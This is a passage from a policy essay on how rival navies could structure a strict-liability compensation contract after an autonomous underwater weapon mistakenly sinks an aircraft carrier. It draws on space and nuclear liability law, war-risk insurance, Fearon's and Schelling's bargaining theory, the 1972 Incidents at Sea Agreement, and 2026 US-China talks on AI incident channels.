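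The contract also needs a rule for the wreck. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state that finds another's space object must return it, but can ask for identifying data first. A similar exchange could work at sea. The engineers would take custody of whatever B recovered from the vehicle, and A would get it back after identifying it and handing over the logs. This would prevent B from taking the vehicle apart to learn its secrets, as Moscow may have feared Canada was doing with Cosmos 954.

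Different parts of the claim need different deadlines. A can check within a day whether it had vehicles in the area, whereas the engineers may need months to find out why one fired. B needs that explanation before it lets its ships back into the strait, but the payment should not depend on it. If the carrier had nuclear reactors, some injuries might appear only decades later. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents generally allows ten years for property claims, but many of its members now allow thirty for personal injury.

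The drafters also have to choose whether the panel's decision will be binding. A binding decision is worth more to B, but either government may refuse to let foreigners decide that it owes $20 billion. The drafters could compromise by making the panel's finding on ownership binding and its explanation of the fault advisory. With strict liability and fixed prices, the finding on ownership would determine most of the amount owed.

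### Where the money would come from

Even a binding decision does not guarantee payment. Under the draft convention for a commission on claims from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the commission's decisions are meant to be binding, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Designed for Justice Dependent on Politics* describes implementation as the plan's weak point.

A and B could each deposit money with a neutral central bank in advance. If A's $20 billion earned half a percentage point less there than A paid to borrow it, the deposit would cost A $100 million a year. A might also worry that B's allies could freeze the account, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. A $2 billion deposit would cost only $10 million a year. It would leave most of the debt unsecured, but B would get some money quickly, and A would have shown it was willing to pay.

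Nuclear accidents posed a similar problem because they were rare but too expensive for any one company to cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the layers of cover that governments devised. A 1957 American law made reactor operators strictly liable and required them to buy private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed a further layer of compensation. The Paris Convention now requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from its member states together. That total of €1.5 billion is far less than the price of an aircraft carrier. The convention also channels every claim to the reactor's operator, so victims need not work out which supplier made the faulty part.

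Tran thinks strict liability, channelling and pooled funds could all be useful for harm that AI causes across borders, but sees serious obstacles. Governments would struggle to define an "AI incident". Channelling, which sends every claim to one company, could bankrupt a small one. Public funds could end up covering firms' losses while the firms keep their profits. Mistrust between the United States and China would make any agreement harder.

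Some of these obstacles are smaller for a contract between navies. All claims would go to the state that owns the vehicle, which can raise far more money than a start-up, and no private company would shift its losses onto taxpayers. The contract could define an incident fairly simply, as an attack on a listed type of ship or aircraft. But A and B distrust each other at least as much as Tran's rivals do.

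Pooling would also help two states much less than it helps a large group. A pool spreads one member's rare loss over many others, so A and B would need other navies to join. Suppose the pool had ten members, including A and B, and each had a one in 1,000 chance each year of mistakenly sinking a $20 billion carrier. The fair contribution would be $20 million per navy per year, or $200 million in total, and the pool would take 100 years to collect the price of one carrier. Members would therefore have to promise in advance to pay more after an accident, and the other eight might refuse to pay for a quarrel between A and B.

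Private insurers could spread the risk more widely, but their standard policies for ships in dangerous waters exclude the worst case. *Revisiting the five powers war risk exclusion* (Kilpatrick, 2024) examines a clause that excludes losses arising from the outbreak of war between any of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. The whole policy also ends automatically when such a war breaks out. British and American insurers announced the first version by 1949, after two world wars in which governments had to take over much of the risk. An American version published in 2023 also excludes liability, and could exclude A's debt from a policy written to cover it. The insurers' association behind that version explained that claims from such a war could exceed the whole industry's resources.

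A single mistaken sinking would probably not trigger the clause. No British or American court has ruled directly on this question, but Kilpatrick infers from related cases that an "outbreak of war" requires continuous and substantial fighting, not an isolated event. Judges ask what an ordinary business person would call a war, whether or not a government has declared one. But if B retaliated and the fighting spread, A's insurer could argue that the torpedoes had started the war and refuse to pay for the carrier.

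If A and B were not both among the five powers, the clause would not apply, but insurers would still have trouble setting a price. They would need to know how often the vehicles raise false alarms, which A would not want to disclose, and they have no history of similar accidents to rely on. They might sell A cover for a damaged patrol boat, but A's treasury would have to guarantee payment for an aircraft carrier.

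### Admissions, other claims and war

A will find it easier to pay if paying is not a confession. The agreement on Cosmos 954 did not mention liability, although Soviet officials had already admitted that the debris was theirs. A and B could likewise agree that A must acknowledge the vehicle as its own, because B needs to know who attacked it, but that payment is not an admission that A broke international law. B might still want an apology, which the contract could require without specifying the wording.

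In return, A will want the payment to end the matter. The Space Liability Convention bars a state from claiming under the treaty while a claim for the same damage is pending in the launching state's courts. A would need broader protection, because the sailors' families could sue in B's courts or elsewhere. B could agree to pay the families itself and stop its courts from hearing their claims against A. Some families would object, since a trial might be their only way to learn what happened.

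The Space Liability Convention has no clause on hostilities, and under general international law a war does not automatically end a treaty. A and B should therefore decide what happens if fighting starts before A has paid. If war ended the contract, as it ends the insurers' policies, A could escape a $20 billion debt by calling B's first retaliatory strike a war. Even if the debt survived, A would be very unlikely to pay it while B was attacking its ports. The best compromise is probably to keep the debt but postpone payment until the fighting stops, and to deduct any damage B does to A by unlawful retaliation. The contract would not cover ships lost later in the war.

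Either state may eventually want to leave the contract. The Space Liability Convention requires a year's notice, which seems a sensible minimum here too. A state that leaves should still owe compensation for accidents that happened before it left.

### A sample contract

The sample below sets a flat price of $20 billion for a carrier and its aircraft, close to the earlier estimate for a ten-year-old ship.

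> This contract covers every armed uncrewed vessel and aircraft of A and B, in the strait and within 200 nautical miles of it. If one of them attacks a crewed ship or aircraft of the other state, the state that owns the weapon pays, whatever made it fire and whether or not anyone was at fault. The owner pays $20 billion for an aircraft carrier lost with its aircraft, $2 million for each person killed, and the sum in the attached list for any other loss. It pays no more than $30 billion for all attacks within 72 hours that have the same cause. It pays less to the extent that it proves the other state caused the attack by tampering or gross negligence. Within 24 hours of an attack, each state tells the other whether it had such weapons in the area. Within ten days, both give their records to three neutral engineers whom they appointed when they signed this contract. The engineers decide within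 90 days whose weapon it was, and their decision is binding. If a state withholds its records and other evidence points to it, the engineers may count the withholding against it. Within a week of the decision, the attacked state receives $2 billion, or the whole sum if it is smaller, from the owner's deposit at a neutral central bank. The owner pays the rest in five yearly instalments. By paying, it accepts that the weapon was its own, but not that it broke the law. Payment settles every claim over the attack, including those of the victims' families, except a claim that the owner's government ordered it. If war breaks out, the owner still owes money for earlier attacks, but may postpone payment, with interest, until the fighting ends. It may deduct the cost of any unlawful retaliation by the attacked state.

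## Testing the contract against a sunk carrier

Suppose A and B signed the sample contract five years before A's vehicle sank the carrier, and that 3,000 people died. A owes $20 billion for the ship and its aircraft and $6 billion for the dead, and the total of $26 billion is below the $30 billion cap. The amount is clear, but B may go to war before it can collect, and A may have sunk the ship on purpose because it knew how much it would have to pay.

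### Before anyone can make a claim

The contract's deadlines are short by the standards of international law but very long for a government that fears a second salvo. A has a day to say whether it had a vehicle in the area, and B may receive no money for more than three months. Schelling argued that wars come from decisions, and B may decide whether to go to war before the first day is over.

The best reply is that the contract can influence B before it pays anything. B knows on the first night that it can expect $26 billion if it holds back, and probably nothing if it starts a war. This should make B more patient, though only slightly. In the earlier calculation, striking at once was better if the probability of war was above 100 ÷ (100 + W), where 100 was the cost of an unnecessary strike and W the cost of waiting when a war had begun. Suppose that losing the payment adds 20 units to the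 cost of an unnecessary strike. The threshold then becomes

120 ÷ (120 + W)

If W is 100, the threshold rises from 50% to about 55%. If B's forces are exposed and W is 300, it rises from 25% to about 29%, so a government with a 30% suspicion would still strike.

Making forces less vulnerable would raise the threshold far more than the contract would. Reducing W from 300 to 100 raises it from 25% to 50% without any contract. The physicist Leo Szilard made a similar point about nuclear weapons in *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate* (1958). He looked ahead to a time when neither America nor Russia could cripple the other's rockets in a surprise attack, and wrote that neither would then need to respond to an accident with an "instant counterblow".

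The drafters could also shorten the first deadline. A's naval headquarters knows where it sent its vehicles even when it cannot contact them, so it could tell B within an hour that one had been in the strait. That message would probably do more than the money to restrain B, provided B believed the rest of what A said.

### Whether B believes A

Payment under the sample contract does not depend on a finding that the sinking was an accident. A could try to obtain such a finding by lying, and B could refuse to accept it. But B still has to judge A's intentions before deciding whether to retaliate.

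*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rivals find it so hard to settle such questions by talking. War damages both sides, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer, and yet wars happen. One of Fearon's answers is that leaders have private information about their strength and their willingness to fight, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, many Russians underrated Japan's army. Japan could not correct them by announcing that its forces were good, because Russia had no reason to believe it. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for that plan.

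Fearon writes about strength and resolve, but A has the same problem showing its intentions, because the logs that might support its story could also help B defeat A's other vehicles.

B can also misrepresent what it believes. If it wants a larger payment or already wants a war, it can call A's explanation false even if the engineers find it convincing. The contract can't prevent this, though neutral engineers would make it harder for B to persuade its allies.

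A could make its claim more believable by taking a step that would harm a guilty state more than an innocent one, such as bringing its other vehicles to the surface. Paying the $26 billion would not help, because a guilty state that expected to gain more than that from the sinking would pay as promptly as an innocent one, and would have had time to set the money aside.

### When the price becomes a licence

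Suppose that A and B are in a crisis over the strait, and that the loss of B's carrier would be worth $40 billion to A. A's government orders the vehicle to attack and plans to blame the software. If B believes the story, A pays $20 billion for the ship. (The payments for the dead are left out to keep the sums simple.) If investigators expose the plan, the payment, sanctions and B's retaliation cost A $60 billion altogether. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected cost is

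0.8 × $20 billion + 0.2 × $60 billion = $28 billion

This is $12 billion less than the gain, so A would profit from the attack. Adding the $6 billion for the dead to the price would raise the expected cost to about $33 billion, which is still too little to deter A.

Suppose there were no contract, and B would retaliate even after a claimed accident, costing A $50 billion. A's expected cost would then be 0.8 × $50 billion + 0.2 × $60 billion, or $52 billion, which is more than A would gain from the attack. A disguised attack is worthwhile under the contract because B accepts money instead of retaliating, and the more reliably the contract prevents retaliation after real accidents, the more useful it is to a government that wants to fake one.

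The figures are illustrative, and the comparison depends heavily on what B would have done without a contract. Governments have often held back after losing ships and aircraft. If B would have accepted an apology and asked for nothing more, a disguised attack would cost A only $12 billion on average without the contract, and the contract would raise that to $28 billion.

| What A faces if B believes it was an accident | Chance of exposure | Expected cost to A | Is an attack worth $40 billion profitable? |
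|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $12 billion | Yes |
| $20 billion payment | 20% | $28 billion | Yes |
| $50 billion retaliation | 20% | $52 billion | No |
| $20 billion payment | 60% | $44 billion | No |

As the last row shows, the contract deters A again if the chance of exposure rises to 60%. The break-even point is 50%.

The drafters have to rely on better verification rather than a higher price, because verification raises the cost for a guilty state without charging an innocent one more. If the chance of exposure were 20%, the price would have to be $35 billion for A to break even. But a state whose weapon had really malfunctioned would also owe $35 billion, for a ship worth much less, and would have more reason to deny that the weapon was its own. The drafters also can't know how much A would gain in some future crisis. If the carrier's loss were worth $60 billion to A, the price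 would have to be $60 billion too.

Exposure also has to come while B is still willing to act on it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) notes that a threat must be credible to be effective, and that its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. Retaliating would hurt B badly, and B may not want to fight over a three-year-old sinking. If late exposure cost A only $30 billion, a disguised attack would cost A $26 billion on average, even with a 60% chance of exposure, and would again be worthwhile for A.

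### What late parents suggest about navies

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a well-known field study, suggests that putting a price on bad behaviour can encourage it. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay when they came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine.

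Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups per centre per week. While it was in force, they averaged about 16. The researchers then had the centres drop the fine, and over the last four weeks the average was nearly 19. In the four centres without a fine, the average went from 10 in the first four weeks to about 8 in the last four.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not rule out either. One is about information. The parents' agreement with the centre did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they had to allow for a serious penalty, such as their child's expulsion. Once the centre announced a small fine, they concluded that it would do nothing worse, and they still believed this after the fine ended. The other explanation is about social norms. Parents had treated the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, but once there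 was a fine, they treated it as a service they could buy.

The first explanation applies fairly well to an attack disguised as an accident. Without a contract, A doesn't know whether B would go to war over a claimed accident, and this uncertainty may deter A. If B signs, A might conclude that B would only ask for money. The second explanation is harder to apply. A navy may feel some obligation not to endanger a rival's sailors, and paying for accidents might weaken that feeling, but nobody has tested this.

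A navy's situation is very different from a late parent's. The fine was less than the 15 to 20 shekels an hour a babysitter earned, whereas $20 billion would be a heavy loss for almost any government. The researchers expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Parents also knew that the centre would notice when they were late, while A could hope to hide its intentions. Parents have some control over when they arrive, but A's navy does not choose when its software attacks the wrong target by mistake. It does choose how much to spend on testing, and it might spend less if it came to regard compensation as a routine expense.

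In France, a city that fined late parents got the opposite result. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The city also told parents about the trouble lateness caused staff. The sample contract similarly keeps a worse sanction available, because payment does not settle a claim that A's government ordered the attack. B would need to say so publicly when it signed and repeat it in a crisis.

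Szilard imagined a government that stopped minding what it would lose. In his satirical future history, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), America and Russia deter each other by threatening to destroy evacuated cities. In 1977 America threatens to demolish two Russian cities if Russia sends troops into Iran, knowing that it would lose two of its own in return. Congress strongly supports the threat. The American construction industry is in a slump, and with so many builders out of work, people feel that the country could soon rebuild whatever it lost.

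Szilard also answered the objection that limiting the damage of war would make war more likely. In an introduction to an excerpt from the story, he accepted that the fear of total destruction may discourage governments from using force, but pointed out that it cannot reduce the chance of war to zero. He doubted the merit of a strategy that made war more terrible to the same degree that it made it less likely. Defenders of a compensation contract could similarly argue that leaving A to fear a war after every accident may deter some disguised attacks, but also makes an honest accident more likely to start one.

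### Collecting from an enemy

Once B has retaliated, A will have little reason to pay. A will still formally owe the debt after the war, but a government at war is unlikely to plan on paying its enemy the $24 billion that its deposit does not cover. If A wins, it could demand that B cancel the debt as a condition of peace.

This is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer an agreement to war and still fail to keep it, because one state would gain by breaking it and nobody can make that state comply. He compares the states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

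In his model, this makes peace impossible when the two sides' expected gains from striking first add up to more than the prize is worth. Suppose that control of the strait is worth 100 units, that whichever navy strikes first has a 65% chance of winning it, and that a war would cost each side 20 units. Each can then expect 65 − 20 = 45 units from striking first. Any split from 45–55 to 55–45 gives both sides at least that much, so it will hold. If a war would cost each side only 10 units, each can expect 55 from striking first. No agreement can give both of them 55 out of 100, so at least one side would always do better to attack.

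Compensation can't solve the problem in the second case, because a payment makes B better off by making A worse off, and the total is still 100. Compensation can help only when some peaceful division would satisfy both sides and the sinking has left B with less than its share.

Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages rarely rule out every agreement. Even in July 1914, he argues, Europe's leaders did not think that one side would always want to attack. He finds it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer agreements that both sides would keep, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. The contract between A and B therefore has a better chance if neither fleet could destroy much of the other in a surprise attack.

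A also has a reason to default in peacetime, because its payments would help B replace the carrier. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise that it won't demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight early. A might similarly fear what B would demand in the strait once it had a new carrier. A could then stop paying, or press its own claims while B was still weak.

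The best reply is that A may one day need B to pay. If B also has armed vehicles at sea, A loses its own protection by refusing to honour the contract. This gives A a good reason to pay for small accidents, which might happen every few years, but a much weaker reason to pay $24 billion, since A could not expect to recover nearly that much from B in future claims.

### What the payment leaves out

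Even if A pays in full and on time, B has lost more than the contract covers. Two million dollars for each death may support the families, but it does not replace the people who died. Courts routinely award money for deaths while recognizing this, so B need not refuse the payment, but it may well not satisfy a country that had lost 3,000 people in one night.

B also has to consider what its other rivals will learn from its response. Fearon points out that a leader may choose a destructive war over a concession that would make other states think the leader was reluctant to fight. Some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. If B accepts money for its carrier, a third state might decide that it could sink another one and pay. B can reply that it is collecting a debt under a contract it signed before the attack, which looks less like backing down than accepting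 an offer made under pressure would. It would still have to convince its rivals that it would fight over a deliberate attack.

B also can't buy a carrier immediately, so A would have an advantage in the strait for years. B could instead spend the $20 billion on aircraft, missiles and submarines that it could get sooner. These might defend its coast quite well, but they couldn't do everything a carrier does far from home.

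### Repairing the contract

The simplest fix is a larger deposit. If A deposited the full $26 billion at the neutral bank, it would lose about $130 million a year, assuming the same half-percentage-point cost as before. B would no longer have to rely on A's willingness to pay. But the deposit would not change A's calculation about a disguised attack, because A would lose the same amount whether the bank or A's treasury paid.

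Joint inspection would help more with that. Before each patrol, the neutral engineers could seal a copy of the vehicle's software and mission file. After a sinking, they could check whether A had handed over the version the vehicle ran, and whether anyone had recently changed its rule for identifying attackers. A's admirals may dislike the idea, but Schelling argues in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005) that cooperating with potential enemies against surprise attack can be part of a sound military policy. Szilard argued in his 1958 draft that two willing governments could find ways to convince each other that they were not cheating, without relying on inspectors to search the countryside for buried bombs.

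Even with inspection, A could disguise an ordered attack as the result of poor engineering. Nobody knows whether sealed copies would raise the chance of exposure from 20% to 60% or only to 30%. At 30%, A could still expect to gain from a disguised attack.

The contract could also require A to withdraw every vehicle of the same type after an attack, until engineers had found and fixed the fault. This would protect B's other ships from the same error and reduce what A could gain from a disguised attack. If A needed the vehicles to exploit the carrier's loss, withdrawing them might lower its gain from $40 billion to $25 billion. Even with only a 20% chance of exposure, the attack's expected cost would still be $28 billion, so A would no longer profit from it. An innocent state would lose some patrols, which seems a fair exchange for being believed. But B would have to be able to count the vehicles,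 and A might keep a few hidden under water.

A more drastic repair would make A give up something equal to what B had lost. Szilard proposed a rule of this kind for nuclear war in 1958. Russia would publish a "price list" of how many American cities it would destroy if America attacked each area under Russian protection. It would give each city four weeks' warning so that everyone could leave. It would then let America destroy the same number of Russian cities of the same size, and would answer any further destruction "one for one". If the listed numbers were too low to deter America, Russia could raise them. The two countries would sort their cities into size categories in advance, to avoid arguing during a crisis about which were equivalent. Szilard expected that no city would actually be destroyed, because neither side would think the gain worth losing its own cities. He admitted that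 being "unprecedented" was a serious defect of his rule.

His rule was for deliberate attacks. The novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, applies a similar exchange to an accident. A technical failure sends American bombers to Moscow. The president cannot save the city, so he orders New York destroyed to convince the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, that America had not intended to attack, according to Time magazine's account of the plot. The sacrifice is convincing because no government would plan to destroy Moscow if it knew it would then have to destroy New York.

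*Nuclear Holocausts*, Brians's study of nuclear war in fiction, calls this ending the least persuasive part of the novel. Brians mentions Herbert Gold's earlier story "The Day They Got Boston", which satirized negotiations over an accidental nuclear war and assumed that nobody could limit the fighting once it had begun.

A could take one of its own carriers out of service, under inspection, until B had a replacement. If this fully restored the balance between the two navies, A would gain nothing from a disguised attack and would still owe $20 billion, even if there were no chance of exposure. Unlike the other repairs, this one would work without anyone having to discover what A had intended.

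Requiring A to lay up a carrier also has serious problems. A may not have one, and the two navies would have to agree in advance on what else was equivalent, as Szilard wanted for cities. A might need the ship against a third rival during the years it was out of service, and nobody could force A to leave it in port. The timing is also difficult, because a guilty state could seize the strait in the first week and lay up its carrier afterwards, while an innocent one would be reluctant to put a carrier out of action on the night it feared B's retaliation.

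### The case for signing

The contract may still be worth having because both governments would know what to expect. Ashley Deeks suggests that if states roughly agree in advance on who is responsible for such accidents, the injured state may react more predictably. An accident would then be less likely to grow into a war. If A has promised to report within 24 hours, B's officers know whom to contact and when to treat silence as a warning sign. Without that promise, a day of silence might mean that A was preparing an attack, or only that its ministries had not yet agreed on a statement.

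However, people may reject after an attack what they accepted in peacetime. In Szilard's story, Russia threatens to destroy one of twelve named American cities, and the American government commissions a poll. It asks residents of the thirty largest cities how America should respond if Russia destroyed Rochester, New York, and 85% of those with an opinion say that America should destroy just one Russian city. Some officials object that people would feel differently if Rochester had actually been destroyed. America backs down, so we never learn whether they were right. Similarly, B's parliament might approve a price for a carrier and then reject it when the ship sank.

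The contract is much more likely to work when the loss is small and nobody dies. Suppose A's vehicle does $40 million of damage to one of B's patrol boats. B's fleet is almost as strong as before, so B has no military reason to strike that night. A's $2 billion deposit would cover the repairs fifty times over, and a shipyard could return the boat to service within months. A would also have little reason to disguise an attack as an accident. If it had a 20% chance of being exposed, and exposure raised its bill from $40 million to $200 million, the expected cost would be $72 million, probably far more than it could gain from putting one patrol boat out of action.

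These smaller claims would also test the arrangements. The engineers could learn whether they could read both navies' records, and each government could see how quickly the other answered. If A had reported three damaged patrol boats on time and paid for all of them, B would have some reason to wait for A's call on the night the carrier sank.

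## Agreeing on warnings and on limits to the weapons

A compensation contract pays out only after an attack, and only if B has not already gone to war. Governments can also agree on rules that make a mistaken attack less likely, and on a way to explain a mistake within hours. Rival navies have used such agreements for more than fifty years, almost entirely for crewed ships and aircraft.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

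In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other at sea. Captains cut across each other's bows, gunners aimed at passing ships, and pilots flew low over carriers. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing its crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

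The agreement requires commanders to keep out of the other navy's formations and to signal with flags, lights and sound when they manoeuvre nearby. They may not shine searchlights at a passing ship's bridge or simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the ship. Pilots may not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each government announces activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead.

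One of the rules deals with the situation that misled A's vehicle. A ship approaching a carrier that is launching or landing aircraft must stay well clear, and the two navies agreed on a special flag signal for the carrier to announce its course and the launch. A lookout on A's frigate who saw that signal would know why the carrier had turned and sped up, but A's vehicle cannot see it because it is under water.

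The agreement sets no minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed ones and the Americans refused, so commanders must judge what is safe. Software needs a number or some other exact rule, so governments that wanted to extend the agreement to autonomous weapons would have to negotiate this issue again.

Officers from both navies meet every year to review the incidents, and between meetings they pass complaints through the naval attachés in each capital. They do this largely in private, so neither side has to defend its captains in public.

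American officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after 1972, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control". Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain some of the improvement. But the navies kept using the agreement in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad, which suggests that the rules themselves were useful.

The agreement's rules did not prevent every collision. On 21 March 1984 the carrier USS Kitty Hawk struck a Soviet submarine that had been shadowing it in the Sea of Japan. The agreement does little to prevent such collisions, because its only rule about submerged vessels requires ships exercising with submarines to show a warning signal. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the two governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass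 through those waters. The agreement can restrain reckless captains but is much less effective when captains are following orders.

### What the United States and China have

The arrangements between the United States and China are looser. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provides for regular meetings about safety at sea but establishes no signals and prohibits no manoeuvres. In 2014 the two governments added a memorandum with rules for encounters between their ships, and extended it to aircraft a year later. The memorandum resembles the 1972 agreement in content but is not legally binding.

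In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials tried for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death. China later asked for about $1 million for the cost of the aircraft's stay, and rejected the Pentagon's offer of $34,567. The crisis was already over by then, so the money played no part in ending it.

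China has also used the meetings to show displeasure, calling off the maritime consultations in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024. Chinese officials have long objected that safety rules make it easier for the US Navy to operate close to China's coast. The Soviet navy had less reason to object in 1972, because its ships were following American ones around the world and were just as likely to be in a collision. China's navy now sails much further from home than it did in 1998, so China may come to see more benefit in firm rules.

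Neither set of rules was written with uncrewed craft in mind, and China and the United States have already had a dispute over one. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while its ship was trying to recover it. An American official said the drone carried markings in English identifying it as US property. China said its sailors had picked up an unknown object to protect passing ships. It returned the drone after five days. The drone was unarmed and nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that markings do little to settle a dispute when governments have not agreed how to respond to them.

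### Rules for weapons without a crew

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft behave around those of other countries. In the same report they suggested marking autonomous systems so that others can recognise them, and closing some areas to them. Under these proposals, A's vehicle would need to carry a recognisable mark, behave predictably near B's ships, and have a map of the places it may not enter.

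Lauren Kahn developed the idea in a 2023 article, *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*. She proposes holding governments to the same standards for autonomous systems as for crewed ones, so A could not excuse itself by saying that the software had decided. Armed forces would resolve incidents through agreed procedures. Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2024, calls for new rules of the road for uncrewed craft in general. Like the sample contract, these rules would apply whether or not an operator was steering A's vehicle.

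A rule requiring A to mark its vehicles could have helped B's carrier avoid the attack. A vehicle on the surface could show a light or transmit a radio code. Under water, it would have to make a noise, such as a coded ping that identifies it as uncrewed and as A's. The carrier could then steer around it, and after an attack B would know at once whose vehicle had been there. But A hides its vehicles partly so that B cannot destroy them in a surprise attack, and a pinging vehicle is easy to find. A might agree to mark the vehicles in the strait and keep others hidden elsewhere.

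B's carrier could instead do some of the signalling by broadcasting an underwater version of the 1972 launch signal, which A's vehicles could treat as evidence that a turn into the wind was harmless. NATO adopted JANUS, a common standard for digital underwater messages, in 2017, so the technology exists. In a war B could send the same signal to disguise an attack, so A would programme its vehicles to ignore it once fighting had begun.

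A distance rule would be hard for the vehicle to follow because it moves slowly. Suppose it has to stay ten nautical miles from the carrier's route. At 5 knots it needs two hours to move that far, and in that time a carrier at 25 knots covers 50 nautical miles. The vehicle would need warning of the carrier long before its microphones could reliably detect the ship in a busy strait. B could announce the passage a day ahead, and would give up little secrecy in a strait where people can see the ship from the shore. A simpler rule would keep armed vehicles out of the main shipping lane.

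Distance would make the vehicle less likely to classify the carrier as an attacker, provided A's frigates also stayed away. Distance alone would not make the carrier safe, because a modern torpedo can travel more than ten miles.

Recall matters most after the first attack, when B fears a second salvo. If a vehicle comes up for messages every six hours, an order to stop takes an average of three hours to reach it, and at most six. If it comes up every hour, the average falls to half an hour, but the vehicle is easier to detect.

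A could also reverse the default, so that a vehicle may fire only within two hours of its last contact with headquarters. After the sinking, A would stop renewing the permission, and every vehicle would disarm itself within two hours, including any that A could not reach. Governments accepted a similar principle for simpler weapons in a Hague convention of 1907, which requires a torpedo to become harmless if it misses and a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving its owner's control. However, an enemy could disarm A's vehicles in wartime by jamming their communications, so a navy would want a way to turn the rule off.

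Under a notification agreement, A's headquarters would tell B soon after an attack that it had vehicles in the strait, where it believes they are, and what it has done to stop them. This would require nothing of the vehicles themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A credible explanation on the first night may help A more than any other measure here.

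| Rule | What it would require | Whether B could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | The vehicle identifies itself by sound, or by light and radio on the surface | Yes, but only for vehicles that B detects |
| Distance | Armed vehicles stay out of the shipping lane | Partly, with sonar and patrols |
| Recall | The vehicle disarms itself two hours after its last contact | No, unless inspectors examine the software |
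| Notification | A's headquarters reports an attack within an hour | Yes, by the time of the message |

### The incident channel and the November statement

The United States and China have begun to discuss accidents involving AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. A mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon would be such an incident.

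The texts that followed are less clear. In the fact sheet that Lonergan quotes, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In its account of the meeting, however, China used the term "AI" and said that the two countries could continue their dialogue, should jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and must keep AI under human control.

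The choice of term could matter after an accident. If "SI" is only another name for AI, A's vehicle is covered. But an official who wanted to avoid the channel could argue that "SI" means superintelligence and that software for sorting ship noises doesn't qualify.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported, citing China's foreign ministry, that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an autonomous weapon sank a carrier, they could therefore use the AI channel, the military one, or both. The military channel is probably better, because officers know where the weapons are and can order them to stop. If the governments don't agree beforehand which channel to use, each may spend the first hours waiting on a different one.

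An earlier attempt began in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The 1972 agreement has lasted much longer, and one likely reason is that it gave the job to two navies, whose officers stay when governments change.

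Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is broader and vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention weapons.

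Trump told NBC that the two leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen that day for a three-way summit. In the resulting text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but included nothing on AI.

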